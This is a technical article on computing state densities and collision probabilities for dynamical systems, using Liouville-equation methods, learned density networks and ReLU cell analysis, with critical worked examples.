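In control theory, density was first used in proofs. Anders Rantzer introduced it as a counterpart to the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases and is used to prove that a system settles down. Rantzer's density was a certificate that one had to guess or search for. Chen and Ames treated density as the actual distribution of states and computed it along trajectories. They also added a source term to the Liouville equation to account for new runs entering the system and finished ones leaving.

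With runs entering at a steady rate, there are two ways to count the total cost of operating the system. One can multiply the number of runs that begin at each state by the future cost of a run from there. Or one can multiply the density at each state by the cost per second of being there. Chen and Ames proved that optimising either quantity solves the same control problem. The second version makes it easy to add limits on where the system may be. Chen, Ahmadi and Ames (2019), in *Optimal Safe Controller Synthesis*, required the density in the danger set to be zero. Their algorithm finds the best controller, computes the resulting density, raises the penalty wherever that density enters the danger set, and repeats. They demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control. The requirement is almost as strict as a worst-case check, since it allows no positive probability of danger, however small. (An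 integral form of the Liouville equation, which *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) uses, also keeps account of the time that runs spend in each region.)

Halder and two colleagues applied the method to road traffic in 2020, in *Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving*. Their software computes the density along sampled trajectories of a car and its neighbours over the next few seconds, and how the collision probability changes over that time. *Characteristic Sensitivity Ensembles for Inference of Hidden Dynamics from Marginal Observations* (2026) applies the method outside safety, using densities carried along trajectories to infer dynamics that can't be observed directly.

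### Carrying density instead of counting runs

The usual way to estimate a density from simulations is to split the state space into bins, count the runs in each, and divide each count by the total number of runs times the bin's volume. Suppose we simulate 1,000 runs of dx/dt = −x² from uniformly distributed starting points and use bins of width 0.01. At t = 1, a bin near zero contains about ten runs, so the typical error in its estimated density is around 30%. Wider bins would hold more runs but blur the shape of the density.

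Solving one extra equation along each run gives the density at the run's current state, with no error from counting. If f and the starting density are correct, this density is correct even for a single run, apart from rounding and integration errors.

Carrying the density has a greater advantage over histograms when there are more state variables. The 2020 traffic study compared the two methods on a four-variable car model with 1,000 runs. Dividing each variable into ten intervals makes 10,000 bins, so 1,000 runs leave at least 90% of them empty. Fifteen intervals make 50,625 bins, at least 98% of them empty. Carrying the density was faster than either histogram. The test was easy for this method, however, because the steering was fixed and the acceleration was a preset function of time. This makes the divergence zero, so the density along each run never changed. In the experiments of Meng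 and colleagues, histograms could not produce a density for the systems with seven or more variables.

None of this improves the estimate of a single probability, because counting unsafe runs needs no bins and its error doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

Carrying the density gives its values only at scattered points, but computing the probability of a region requires values in between. Averaging the carried values counts crowded places twice, because they have both higher values and more points. In the example at t = 1, the average over all runs is 7/3, and multiplying it by the length of the reachable set, 0.5, gives a total probability of 1.17 instead of 1.

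*Propagation and reconstruction of re-entry uncertainties using continuity equation and simplicial interpolation* (Trisolini and Colombo, 2021) reports that an earlier method based on averaging within bins agreed poorly with random sampling. Its method instead connects the points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and interpolates inside each one. Long, thin triangles can bridge gaps that no run has entered, so the method removes those above a size threshold. In a two-dimensional test with a known function, plain interpolation had an average error of 2.2% and a maximum error of 11.9% over ten points. Also using the function's slope removed nearly all the error, but the test function was quadratic, which suits this correction perfectly.

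For a steep re-entry to Earth, they tracked the density along 750 runs with uncertain altitude, speed, flight angle and ballistic coefficient (a measure of how little the air slows the craft). Choosing the threshold for the triangles took about a minute on a laptop, which they thought might be too long compared with the other steps. The triangulation can also run out of memory as the number of variables grows, so they split the points into slices and processed each one separately.

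## How does a neural network learn the density without being shown it?

Computing the density along simulated runs takes one simulation per starting state and leaves gaps between the runs. A neural network trained on a limited number of runs can fill these gaps by estimating the density for a new state or starting state without another simulation.

### A network for one starting distribution

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Venturi and colleagues (2019), in *Density Propagation with Characteristics-based Deep Learning*, trained a network that takes a state x and a time t and outputs ln ρ(x, t). They simulated runs, computed the density along each one, and used the results as training data, so this network was shown the density, at least along those runs.

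Their loss, the quantity that training minimizes, combined the squared error in ln ρ at the data points with the squared residual of the Liouville equation, much as DeepReach uses the residual of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Software can compute the Liouville residual at any state and time by differentiating the network, so training can use extra points without simulating them. Random points can't entirely replace simulation runs, because the density may gather on thin curves that random points miss.

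The combination needed few runs. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues used 500 runs, each recorded at 80 moments, for the Kraichnan–Orszag system, the three-variable turbulence model. They got about the same accuracy by starting with 250 runs and adding more only when a statistical test indicated they were needed.

The density was harder to learn for a satellite steered by reaction wheels, which had six variables for orientation and rotation and a seventh for the unknown strength of its actuators. The density grew almost exponentially over the two simulated seconds, and a network trained on the whole period at once was quite inaccurate. Training on the first half-second and then extending the period in three stages worked much better, using 984 runs in all. The researchers concluded that the method suits densities with complicated shapes whose magnitude doesn't vary too drastically over time.

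Every density value in the training data depends on the starting density. An engineer who changes the starting density can keep the old runs but has to recompute the densities along them and retrain the network.

### Learning the growth factor

Meng and colleagues removed this restriction by training a network to predict G, the factor by which density grows along a run, which doesn't depend on the starting density. Their network takes a start x₀ and a time t. It outputs the state reached, Φ(x₀, t), and a number z that determines the growth factor:

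G(x₀, t) = exp(t·z).

Since ln G is minus the integral of the divergence, z is minus the average divergence along the run so far. For dx/dt = −x² starting at x = 1, G is 4 at t = 1, so z is ln 4, or about 1.39. The divergence, −2x, rises from −2 to −1 over the same second.

An average like this is much easier for a network to output than G. One of the ten test systems is an inverted pendulum whose controller settings vary from run to run. With the values Meng and colleagues list, the pendulum's divergence is constant during a run and lies between about −0.4 and −21 per second. After one second, G ranges from 1.5 to 1.2 billion, while z ranges only from 0.4 to 21.

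The exponential also makes G equal 1 at t = 0, as it should. Without this constraint, a network could satisfy dG/dt = −(∇·f)G exactly by outputting G = 0 everywhere.

The network is small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear on each of many polyhedral pieces of its input space. The probability calculation later uses these pieces.

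### Training without density values

The training data consist of runs recorded at intervals of Δt, together with the divergence of the dynamics at each recorded state. The loss is

L = λ · Σ |Φ̂ − x|² + Σ [ΔĜ/Δt + Ĝ·(∇·f)]².

Hats mark the network's outputs, x is the recorded state, and ΔĜ is the change in Ĝ over the next time step. The constant λ sets the relative weights of the squared state error and the squared residual of the equation for G.

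The density does not appear in this formula. The network can still learn G because the equation dG/dt = −(∇·f)G has only one solution that starts at G = 1.

In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x² with a start at 1, the state at t = 1 is 0.5 and the divergence is −1, so G should grow at a rate equal to its own value. If the network outputs 3.9 at t = 1 and 4.2 at t = 1.1, its G grows at a rate of 3 instead of the required 3.9, so the residual is −0.9. Training adjusts the network to shrink such residuals at all the recorded states.

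The finite time step introduces an error that more training can't remove. A network with zero residual would multiply G by 1 − Δt·(∇·f) at each step, but the correct factor for a constant divergence is exp(−Δt·(∇·f)). In the example, steps of 0.1 give G = 3.82 at t = 1 instead of 4, and steps of 0.01 give 3.98.

The error is much larger when the divergence is strong. For the most heavily damped pendulum, with steps of 0.02 seconds, each step multiplies G by 1.42 instead of 1.52. After 50 steps, G is about 39 million instead of 1.2 billion, so the density is too low by a factor of about 30. Training on ln G would avoid this, because its rate of change is −∇·f, so the single-step formula is exact whenever the divergence is constant.

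### Finding the divergence of a black box

The loss needs the divergence at every recorded state. Its source differs between the test systems, as these six examples show.

| System | State variables | Time step | Source of the divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraichnan–Orszag | 3 | 0.125 s | zero everywhere |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.02 s | damping setting, constant during a run |
| Ground robot | 4 | 0.05 s | neural controller |
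| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.1 s | neural controller |
| F-16 | 13 | 0.033 s | numerical estimate |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 0.15 s | neural controller |

The ground robot's equations of motion have zero divergence if its commands are fixed in advance, so all the spreading and squeezing comes from how the controller changes the turning rate with heading and the acceleration with speed. Software can calculate these responses exactly by differentiating the controller network.

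For the black-box F-16, Meng and colleagues estimated the divergence with central differences. For each state variable xᵢ, they raised it by a tiny amount ε, lowered it by the same amount, and compared the resulting rates of change:

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ ≈ [fᵢ(xᵢ + ε) − fᵢ(xᵢ − ε)] / (2ε),

with all the other variables held fixed. Adding the 13 results gives the divergence. This takes 26 evaluations of the dynamics for each recorded state. With 10,000 runs of 106 time steps, the total is about 28 million.

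The method therefore works only for a black box that people can query at states they choose. Recorded flights would not be enough, because they show how the aircraft moved from the states it passed through, but not how it would have moved if only the roll angle had been slightly different. Another recorded flight will usually differ in all 13 variables at once.

The simulator also has to be precise. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value Meng and colleagues used, an error of one millionth in a single reported rate changes the estimated derivative by 50. Even slight random noise in the simulator's output would make the estimate useless unless ε were much larger.

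### Noise and switching controllers

Some of the test systems include what Meng and colleagues call noise or uncertainty, but it stays constant during each run. In the platoon, the "noise" in the vehicles' motion is a number between −0.01 and 0.01, added as an extra state variable, raising the total from 15 to 16. In the cruise-control system, the error in perceiving speed is also a constant added as a state variable. These tests therefore cover unknown constants, but not gusts or other random forces.

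Controllers that switch abruptly cause a different problem. Suppose a car's only state variable is its position, and its software cuts the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second as it passes a sign. The divergence is zero on both sides of the sign, so integrating it gives G = 1. But two possible positions 10 metres apart before the sign are 5 metres apart after it, because the one in front slows down first. The density has doubled, so the correct value is G = 2.

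The whole change in density happens at the sign, where the speed jumps and the divergence is undefined. Central differences would detect it only if a recorded state lay within ε of the sign. In general, when a switch depends on the state but doesn't move it, the switch multiplies the density by the speed at which runs approach the switching boundary divided by the speed at which they leave it.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system first levels the wings and then pulls up, so the density may jump when the system changes phase, and the loss has no term for such jumps. If the software stores which phase it is in, the phase is part of the state, and the 13 variables alone do not determine what happens next. An ordinary ReLU controller causes neither problem, because its output is continuous even where its slope changes abruptly.

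### How accurate the learned densities were

For each of the ten systems, Meng and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs, trained on 80% of them and kept the rest for validation. Training took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. To obtain reference densities, they computed the density along another 20,000 to 100,000 runs. They then measured the KL divergence of each method's estimate from the reference.

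The comparison methods included histograms and kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at every sampled state and adds the bumps together. In the systems with seven or more variables, where the histograms failed, the network's KL divergence was 30.13% to 99.87% lower than that of kernel density estimation. The network's largest improvement over histograms was on the Kraichnan–Orszag system, where its KL divergence was 99.69% lower.

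The Kraichnan–Orszag result is less impressive than it sounds because the system, though its states are hard to predict, is about the easiest possible test of predicting how density grows. Its divergence is zero, so G is exactly 1 for every run and the network only has to learn to output z = 0. A histogram still has to reconstruct the whole shape of the density from counts.

The network was more accurate than kernel density estimation on larger systems, but the results don't establish that its densities were accurate. Kernel density estimation gets worse as the number of variables grows, so an error 30% smaller may still be large. The network also had more information, since it used the divergence as well as the sampled states, while the other methods used only the states.

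For the F-16, the reference itself may be wrong. Carrying the density along a run requires the divergence, which for this system can only be estimated numerically. If the estimates miss a jump at a switch, the reference misses it too. The test can therefore show that the network reproduces the integration, but not that the integration is right.

The one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x² allows a cleaner comparison because its density has an exact formula. Meng and colleagues built histograms from 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 runs, and used only 10,000 for their own method. On 200 separate test samples, their method had the lowest KL divergence, even compared with the histogram built from 100 times as many runs. This is good evidence for using the Liouville equation but weaker evidence for using a neural network, because carrying the density along each run without a network also avoids counting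 errors, and interpolating between runs is easy in one dimension.

### What the error theory covers

Meng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that enough training data will make the errors small. It concerns the loss on new runs drawn from the same distribution as the training runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the chance that the average loss exceeds a tolerance γ is at most

K · [R² · (log³N)/γ² + 2 log(log(4B/γ)/δ)/N].

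Here N is the number of training runs, B is a limit on the size of the loss, and K is a constant. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily networks of this kind can fit random patterns. The paper argues that R shrinks as N grows, so the bound falls towards zero.

(Once training is over, the average loss is a fixed number, so it is odd to speak of the chance that it exceeds γ. The statement makes more sense if it refers to the chance that a single new run has a loss above γ.)

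The bound gives no usable figure for any of the ten systems because K has no stated value. The bound also assumes that training fits all the recorded runs as required. To support the argument, Meng and colleagues trained networks for the Van der Pol oscillator on up to 80,000 samples and found that test error fell steadily towards zero.

Even a small loss does not guarantee a small error in the density at a particular state. Part of the reason is that an average can hide a few bad runs. In addition, the same residual can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose the residual is 0.05 throughout a run of 2.5 seconds:

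- If the divergence is −1, the true G rises to 12.2 and the network's G to 12.7, an error of about 5%.
- If the divergence is 1, as at the centre of the Van der Pol oscillator, the true G falls to 0.082 and the network's G only to 0.128, an error of 56%.

Both runs contribute equally to the loss, so training tends to leave larger relative errors where the density is thinning out than where it is growing.

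### A check that training leaves out

The growth factor G also equals 1/|det J|, where J is the Jacobian of the flow map. The network of Meng and colleagues predicts both G and the final state. The Jacobian of the predicted final state with respect to the initial state gives a second value of G, and the loss does not require the two values to agree.

After training, a user could check whether the learned Φ and G agree by differentiating Φ to get J and multiplying |det J| by G. The product should be 1. If the network gives G = 4 for some starting point but |det J| is 0.3, the product is 1.2, so the predicted probability around that run is 20% higher than it was at the start.

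This check needs no further simulations and doesn't use the divergence, so it can expose errors in the original training data. In the example of the car and the sign, a 10-metre gap shrinks to 5 metres in the recorded positions. A well-trained flow map would therefore have a determinant of 0.5 there, while the learned G would be 1, and this mismatch would reveal the missing jump.

However, a mismatch doesn't show which output is wrong. Training fits the values of Φ but not its slopes, and a ReLU network can predict states well while its slopes are rough. Agreement doesn't prove that the values are correct either, since both could be wrong by the same factor.

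One could instead compute G from the learned flow map alone, without the divergence. Recorded runs would then be enough if they covered the starting region densely. But the determinant can become extremely small. For the most heavily damped pendulum, it is less than one billionth after a second, so ordinary errors in the fitted slopes would swamp it.

### Adding control inputs

Each network described so far works for only one fixed controller. A vehicle that plans its own route needs densities for many possible routes, and retraining the network for each one would take far too long. Making the planned controls an input to the network avoids this retraining.

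Meng, Qiu and colleagues (2022) did this for a car and a hovercraft in *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States for Safe Autonomous Motion*. Including the reference controls raised the number of dimensions to between seven and ten. They doubled each of the three layers to 128 neurons and simulated 50,000 runs with random starts, routes and disturbances. Training on 40,000 of these took less than an hour.

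*Density Planner* (Lützow, Meng and colleagues, 2022) goes further with a method for steering a car among moving obstacles. The planned route consists of a turning rate and an acceleration for each of ten seconds, so the controls alone account for 20 of the network's inputs. The network has seven layers of 150 neurons. Lützow's master's thesis, *Minimizing Collision Risk in Density-based Motion Planning* (2022), describes the training in more detail.

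The network predicts the car's deviation from the planned route rather than its position on the map. A tracking controller keeps the car near the route, so this deviation stays fairly small wherever the route goes. The planner can calculate the route itself and add the deviation to it.

The network's other output is ln G. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Lützow calculated ln G along each simulated run and trained the network to match it, so the training data include how the density changes. This adds little computation, because the earlier loss already required the divergence at every recorded state, and summing those divergences along a run and multiplying by −Δt gives an estimate of ln G. Leaving density values out of the training data therefore saves no simulator calls. It also has the disadvantage, described above, that equal residuals can produce very unequal errors. Matching ln G directly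 penalises a 10% error equally whether the density is high or low.

The network's main benefit is speed. Predicting ten seconds of motion and density from 500 starting points took 11.6 seconds by integration and 0.3 seconds with the network. The planner adjusts a route up to 100 times, with new predictions each time. Making 100 sets of predictions would take about 19 minutes by integration and 30 seconds with the network.

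The error in ln G remained "quite high" after training, although maps of the predicted density looked similar to those from the Liouville equation. Lützow calls the density network the weakest point of the planner. It sometimes failed to approximate the true distribution, and a route chosen using its predictions could then have a high collision cost. The training method also requires the dynamics to be deterministic and known exactly, so it can't be used on many black-box systems.

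The choice of training runs can affect how well the network predicts the density. In randomly generated environments, the planner's routes had a lower average collision risk when the car's heading sensor was biased than when it was perfect. Lützow and colleagues attribute this to the network predicting the density better for cars with a biased sensor, because most of the training data came from such cars.

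## How is the learned density turned into a probability of an unsafe state?

The density network of Meng and colleagues takes the starting state as its input, so it can't be integrated over an obstacle directly. Software has to find the starting states that lead to the obstacle, then use the network's other output, z, to compute the density of runs there. It can do this exactly for the network because a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

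### Splitting the network into cells

A ReLU neuron is off when its input is negative and on when its input is positive. As long as no neuron switches, the network is one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Each neuron's on/off condition is a linear inequality, so the starting states that share an on/off pattern form a polyhedron, called a cell. Together, the cells cover the starting region.

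Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) is an algorithm for finding the cells. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe how it works:

1. Run the network on one starting state and record which neurons are on.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern and drop any that the others already imply.
3. Treat each remaining inequality as a face of the cell. Cross the face by switching the neuron responsible, along with any others that switch at the same boundary.
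4. Repeat in the new cell until no unexplored neighbours remain.

An affine function turns a polyhedron into another polyhedron, so the software can also compute exactly where each cell ends up. Meng and colleagues used the first version of the algorithm, from *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020).

RPM can stop at the first failure it finds, whereas other exact tools work through the network layer by layer and have no result until the end. Vincent and Schwager tested RPM on ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. It found failures in two networks in 0.01 seconds each, while the fastest other exact tool took 5 to 7 seconds. On two safe networks, RPM took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the other tool. RPM can't stop early when computing a probability, because every cell that reaches the unsafe set adds to the total.

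### From cells to a probability

An appendix by Meng and colleagues gives the calculation for a fixed time t:

1. Describe the unsafe set by linear inequalities.
2. Intersect the image of each cell with the unsafe set.
3. Find the smallest and largest z in the overlap. Since z varies linearly there, this is a linear program, a standard problem that software solves quickly.
4. Multiply the starting density at the cell's centre by exp(t·z) for both values of z. This gives a lower and an upper density.
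5. Multiply both by the volume of the overlap, measured in state space.
6. Add up the results over all cells.

The earlier example, dx/dt = −x² with uniform starts between 0 and 1, shows the steps. The unsafe states are those with x at least 0.4 at t = 1, and the true risk is 1/3. Suppose a tiny network has one neuron that switches within the starting range, h = max(0, x₀ − 0.8), and its outputs at t = 1 are

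state = 0.556x₀ − 0.278h and z = 1.469x₀ − 0.416h.

Apart from rounding, these are correct for starts at 0, 0.8 and 1 and slightly wrong for starts in between. The network has two cells, and both reach the unsafe set.

| | Starts from 0 to 0.8 | Starts from 0.8 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States reached | 0 to 0.444 | 0.444 to 0.5 |
| Unsafe part | 0.4 to 0.444 | 0.444 to 0.5 |
| Length of unsafe part | 0.044 | 0.056 |
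| z in the unsafe part | 1.058 to 1.176 | 1.176 to 1.386 |
| Density | 2.88 to 3.24 | 3.24 to 4 |
| Probability | 0.128 to 0.144 | 0.180 to 0.222 |

The total is between 0.308 and 0.366, and the true value is 0.333. Smaller cells would narrow this range because z would vary less within each one.

The main text of the paper uses a different formula, multiplying the later density by the volume of the starting cell. This is correct only if the motion preserves volume. In the example, the probabilities of all states would add up to between 1.45 and 3.39 instead of 1. With the appendix formula, they add up to between 0.62 and 1.66. Meng and colleagues refer readers to both places, so it is not clear which formula produced their published risks.

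### Working from the starting states alone

The backward version finds the starting states that become unsafe. For each cell, the software substitutes the affine formula for the final state into the inequalities that describe the unsafe set, which turns them into inequalities on the starting state. Together with the cell's own inequalities, these define the set of starting states in that cell that become unsafe.

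In the example, the network's state reaches 0.4 when x₀ = 0.72, so the dangerous starts run from 0.72 to 1. With uniform starts, their probability is 0.28. Meng and colleagues compute this probability by multiplying the volume of each dangerous piece by the starting density at its centre. The calculation doesn't need the growth factor G, because the probability of being in A at time t equals the probability of starting in B.

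The search can sometimes skip most of the cells. If the learned map from starting state to final state is continuous and has a continuous inverse, the starting states that lead into a single connected region are also connected. The software then only has to explore neighbours of cells already found to lead there. Vincent and Schwager used this to trace a target region back through ten steps of a learned Van der Pol model. They explored 2,735 cells instead of 33,946, which took 1 minute instead of 16. The exact flow map of the systems studied here always has an inverse, but a learned map may not. Vincent and Schwager found that many of theirs did.

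The backward answer of 0.28 lies outside the forward range of 0.308 to 0.366, even though both come from the same network. The forward calculation uses the learned G, while the backward one implicitly uses 1/|det J|, the growth factor that follows from the learned states. The two answers agree when G·|det J| averages 1 over the dangerous starts, weighted by the starting density. Within a cell, |det J| is constant but G usually varies, so some mismatch is almost unavoidable. For the dangerous starts in the example's first cell, G·|det J| is between 1.6 and 1.8.

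Here the forward calculation is closer to the truth because the network's density is nearly right in the unsafe region, but the network predicts that dangerous starting states begin at 0.72 instead of 0.667. Other errors would make the backward calculation more accurate. For example, if z were too low by 0.2 everywhere, the forward answer would fall by 18% and the backward answer would not change. Running both calculations is therefore another way to detect an inconsistent network.

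### What the bounds leave out

The lower and upper bounds account for the variation of z within each overlap, but not for the variation of the starting density. If starts are uniform, this makes no difference. If slow starts are more common, with density 2(1 − x₀), the method uses the density at the two cell centres, which is 1.2 at 0.4 and 0.2 at 0.9, and gives a range of 0.190 to 0.217. The true risk is 1/9, or 0.111, and integrating the network's own density exactly gives 0.104. Both are well below the lower bound, because the dangerous starts in the first cell are all near its upper end, where the starting density is well below 1.2.

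Meng and colleagues describe the centre value as an approximation that improves as the cells get smaller. It is safer to use the lowest and highest starting density among the dangerous starts in each cell. In the example, this widens the range to 0.051 to 0.170, which contains both values. The backward method has less approximation error because it evaluates the density at the centre of each dangerous piece rather than the centre of the whole cell. Here it gives 0.078, the exact probability of the network's dangerous starts.

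As with any surrogate, even a correct bound applies only to the trained network. In the uniform case, the probability that the network's predicted state is unsafe is exactly 0.28, which is 16% below the true risk. The cell calculation does not measure this gap.

### The ground robot's collision risk

Meng and colleagues applied the method to their simulated ground robot, which drives towards a goal past an obstacle. The starting position, heading and speed followed a bell-shaped distribution with its tails cut off. As they reduced its spread σ from 1.0 to 0.02, using the same trained network, the bound on the collision probability fell from 0.04236 to about 0.0000035, a factor of 12,000. A worst-case check would have reported a possible collision for every value of σ.

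The smaller figure is especially sensitive to the use of cell centres. Suppose a cell is 0.1 wide in one variable and the peak of the starting distribution lies on its edge. With σ = 0.02, the cell contains half the probability, but the density at its centre is only 4% of the peak, so the method gives it a probability of 0.088, which is too low by a factor of 5.7. The same error in all four variables would make the probability too low by a factor of about 1,000. For other cells, the probability can be too high. The cells have to be small compared with σ to avoid these errors.

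The method is fast partly because the cells don't depend on the obstacle or the starting density, so they can be computed in advance. Meng and colleagues also put a box around each polyhedron and tested whether the boxes overlapped before running the slower test on the polyhedra. This cut the time to check 50 time steps from about 3.1 to 0.8 seconds on a 12-core processor.

The paper reports a rate above 50 checks per second, but this counts each time step as a separate check. Checking one time step takes about 0.016 seconds. Checking the whole 2.5 seconds of motion takes 0.8 seconds, so the robot could run the full check only slightly more than once per second.

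The timed test also addressed an easier question, whether any runs reach the obstacle with a density in a given range. At low density, 303 polyhedra overlapped the obstacle, compared with two at medium density and none at high density. The times are published alongside these counts and a yes-or-no answer, so they may not include computing the volumes needed for a probability. The test's starting speeds are given as 0 to 1, whereas the training runs started at 1 to 1.5. Unless this is a misprint, the network was extrapolating, which affects the answers but not the run time.

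### Why the method stops at four variables

RPM worked on only four of the ten test systems: the Van der Pol oscillator, the double integrator (a simple model of position and speed), the ground robot, and a car that tracks a reference point. On the other six, it ran into numerical problems while dividing up the starting region. Meng and colleagues put the limit at four state variables. (Their summary table lists the car as having five, but its equations have four.) The number of variables doesn't fully explain the failures, since RPM also failed on the three-variable Kraichnan–Orszag system and the four-variable pendulum.

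The number of cells is a large part of the problem. Vincent and Schwager say that, as a rule of thumb, it grows like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. The density network has 192 hidden neurons, so with time fixed, the rule gives about 37,000 cells for two state variables, 1.4 billion for four and 5 × 10²⁹ for the F-16's thirteen.

The actual number of cells can be much lower. A Van der Pol model with 40 neurons had 248 cells, while the rule gives 1,600. But even systems with few state variables can be slow to analyse. RPM took 44 hours to find the 93,298 cells of a two-input network that modelled an aircraft steering along a runway using camera images.

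### Interpolating between sampled points

In 2022, Meng and colleagues replaced RPM with a method based on sampled points. Adding the planned controls for their car and hovercraft had given the networks so many inputs that RPM was either too slow or failed altogether. The new method has four steps:

1. Draw starts uniformly from the allowed region and use the network to predict their later states and densities.
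2. Form the convex hull of the predicted states, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.
3. Interpolate the density between the states by connecting them into triangles, as Trisolini and Colombo did for re-entry.
4. Draw new points uniformly from the hull. Divide the sum of the interpolated densities at the unsafe points by the sum at all the points.

The division in the last step cancels any error that multiplies every density by the same factor. The forward RPM calculation has no such correction.

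In a test with the car, 50 million simulated runs gave a collision probability of about 0.00005. The interpolation method gave a nonzero estimate with 500 points, while counting collisions gave no meaningful estimate below 64,000 runs. Meng and colleagues describe this as using less than a hundredth of the samples, but they had already trained the network on 40,000 runs. The saving in runs is therefore small for a single estimate and becomes large only when a planner reuses the network many times.

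With 512,000 points, the method took 31.8 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for simulating and counting. Connecting the points took most of the extra time. In the worst case, the time for this step grows with the square of the number of points when there are four variables and with the cube when there are six. The planner used 1,000 points, which took about 2 seconds.

The method gives a single estimate, with no lower or upper bound. The hull can include places that no run reaches. If some runs pass to the left of an obstacle and the rest to the right, the hull covers the obstacle and the interpolation assigns density to it. This contradicts the claim by Meng and colleagues that the method returns zero whenever the true probability is zero. Deleting oversized triangles, as in the re-entry method, would reduce this problem. The method can also underestimate the probability, because the sampled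 points may miss the extremes of the reachable set and leave reachable unsafe states outside the hull.

### Newer tools that could replace RPM

Several newer tools compute the probability that a neural network's output satisfies a condition when its input is random. If applied to a learned flow map with the starting state as the random input, they would do the backward calculation without needing z or G.

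*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem of the cell centres. Like RPM, the method divides a ReLU network into cells. It then integrates the input density exactly over the relevant part of each cell, provided that the density is piecewise polynomial. Other densities can be enclosed between two piecewise polynomials, which gives guaranteed bounds. The method still has to list the cells, and the worked example is a network with two inputs and 12 neurons.

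If bounds on the probability are enough, it isn't necessary to list every cell. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN, the bounding method described earlier, to classify each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. The Gaussian input distribution gives the probability of each box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The software repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box, using sampled points to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

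On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, the gap between the two bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. The gaps were 0.046 to 0.120 with ProbStar, an earlier tool. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues got gaps of 0.08 to 0.65. With intervals this wide, a reader could not distinguish the ground robot's smallest reported risk from one a thousand times larger.

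For systems with more variables, it may be better to split on neurons than on inputs. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) consider two cases for a chosen neuron, on and off, and bound the probability in each. They repeat this with more neurons until they can tell whether the total probability is above a required level, which was 95% in most of their tests. In theory, the method always reaches the correct answer for a ReLU network, but they estimated the probabilities of the cases by random sampling, so their answers are correct only with a certain statistical confidence, which was above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

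Their method solved 48% of the ACAS Xu problems within a limit of two minutes per problem, compared with 92% for an earlier tool that splits the inputs. On language-processing networks with 30 inputs, it solved over 99%, compared with 42% for the earlier tool. The F-16 and the eight-car platoon, with 13 and 16 state variables, fall between these two cases in dimension. The F-16 would suit the method because its unsafe set, altitude below zero, is a single linear inequality, the only kind of condition that Wang and Tsiotras consider. A box-shaped obstacle combines several inequalities, so the method would have to be extended to handle it.

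## What is the chance of ever entering the unsafe region?

Each probability computed so far from a learned density applies to a single moment. Even exact densities for every moment do not determine the chance that the system will be unsafe at some point during a run.

Suppose many robots stand evenly spaced around a circular track, and 1% of the track is unsafe. If the robots stay where they are, only 1% of them are ever unsafe. If they all drive a full lap at the same speed, every one of them is unsafe at some point. In both cases, the density of robots is uniform around the track at every moment. The density gives the share of robots in the unsafe part at each moment, but not whether they are the same robots as a moment earlier.

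Counting simulated runs avoids this difficulty, because a run counts as a failure if it ever enters the unsafe region. Methods based on densities need an extra step.

### Adding up the risks

In their 2022 planner, Meng and colleagues computed the probability of being inside each obstacle at each time step and called the sum over all steps and obstacles the collision risk. This sum is a union bound, since the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

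The sum of the risks at each step can be far higher than the chance of ever entering the unsafe set. If 1 run in 100 enters the set and stays for 20 steps, the risk at each of those steps is 0.01. The sum is 0.20, but the chance of entering is 0.01. If a different 1% of runs were inside the set at each step, the chance of entering would be 0.20. The risks at each step are the same in both cases, so the chance of ever entering can't be calculated from them alone.

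Meng and colleagues trained their network on runs of 50 steps, each 0.02 seconds long. Over 50 steps, the sum of the risks at each step can be up to 50 times the true chance of hitting one obstacle. Their planner limits the sum to 0.0001, so it could reject a path whose true risk was 0.000002. The sum can also exceed 1. For dx/dt = −x² with uniform starts, the chance that x is ever 0.4 or more is 0.6, but the risks at t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 add up to 4.76.

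The sum can also be too low, because it leaves out entries between time steps. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres in half a second, so checking every half second could miss a collision with a pedestrian. Shorter steps catch more entries, but halving the step roughly doubles the sum.

Paiola and colleagues observed both errors in simulations of a small round robot passing a round obstacle. On a straight path through the obstacle's expected position, a sum over 25 waypoints underestimated the true probability of collision. With enough waypoints, the sum implied that a collision was certain even on the safest path.

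If no noise acts during the run, a learned flow map allows a simple correction that counts each start only once. For each sampled start, software can predict the states at all time steps, mark the start as dangerous if any state is unsafe, and weight it by the starting density. But this method no longer interpolates between the points, so it misses a small dangerous region that contains none of the sampled starts.

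### When the steps are not separate chances

How the risks at different steps combine depends on what is uncertain. Paiola and colleagues compare three assumptions:

- Each step is an independent chance of collision, as when rocks fall at random in a mine. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.01 then give 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 0.18.
- The uncertain positions stay fixed throughout the run, as with a pillar whose location is poorly known. Passing the same place twice adds no risk.
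- Only newly covered ground adds risk at each step. This suits a boat in a minefield where the mines drift slightly, so returning by the same route is not automatically safe.

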